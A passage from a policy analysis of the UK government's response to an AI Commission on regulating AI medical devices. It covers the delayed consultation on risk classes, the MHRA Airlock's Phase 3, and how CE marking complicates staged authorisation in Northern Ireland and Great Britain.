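New fines would also need a legal basis. The government will consult on definitions and risk classes in response to the Commission's first recommendation. Many of the other recommendations depend on that one, because a company needs to know whether its product is a device before it can know which duties apply. The consultation will not begin until 2027, so the government cannot complete the new framework in 2026 as it promised.

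Work on the Airlock progressed fastest, with the MHRA opening applications for Phase 3 on the day of the government's response. Companies, regulators and health organisations will test ways of monitoring AI devices in use and managing them safely, and the MHRA plans to base future guidance on the results. The tests should help show how much checking is enough, provided they include ordinary hospitals as well as the keenest ones.

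The government also promised to carry out the recommendations across the UK, as Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reported. That will be difficult in Northern Ireland, because a new British authorisation for the early stage would not replace the CE mark that devices need there.

The CE mark could also weaken staged authorisation in Great Britain. If the MHRA's plan to recognise eligible CE-marked devices indefinitely goes ahead, a company that already has a European certificate will have little reason to put its X-ray tool through a supervised British stage. The new route would mostly attract companies that want to sell in Britain first, or whose products are too unusual to get a European certificate quickly, and close supervision would matter most for those products.
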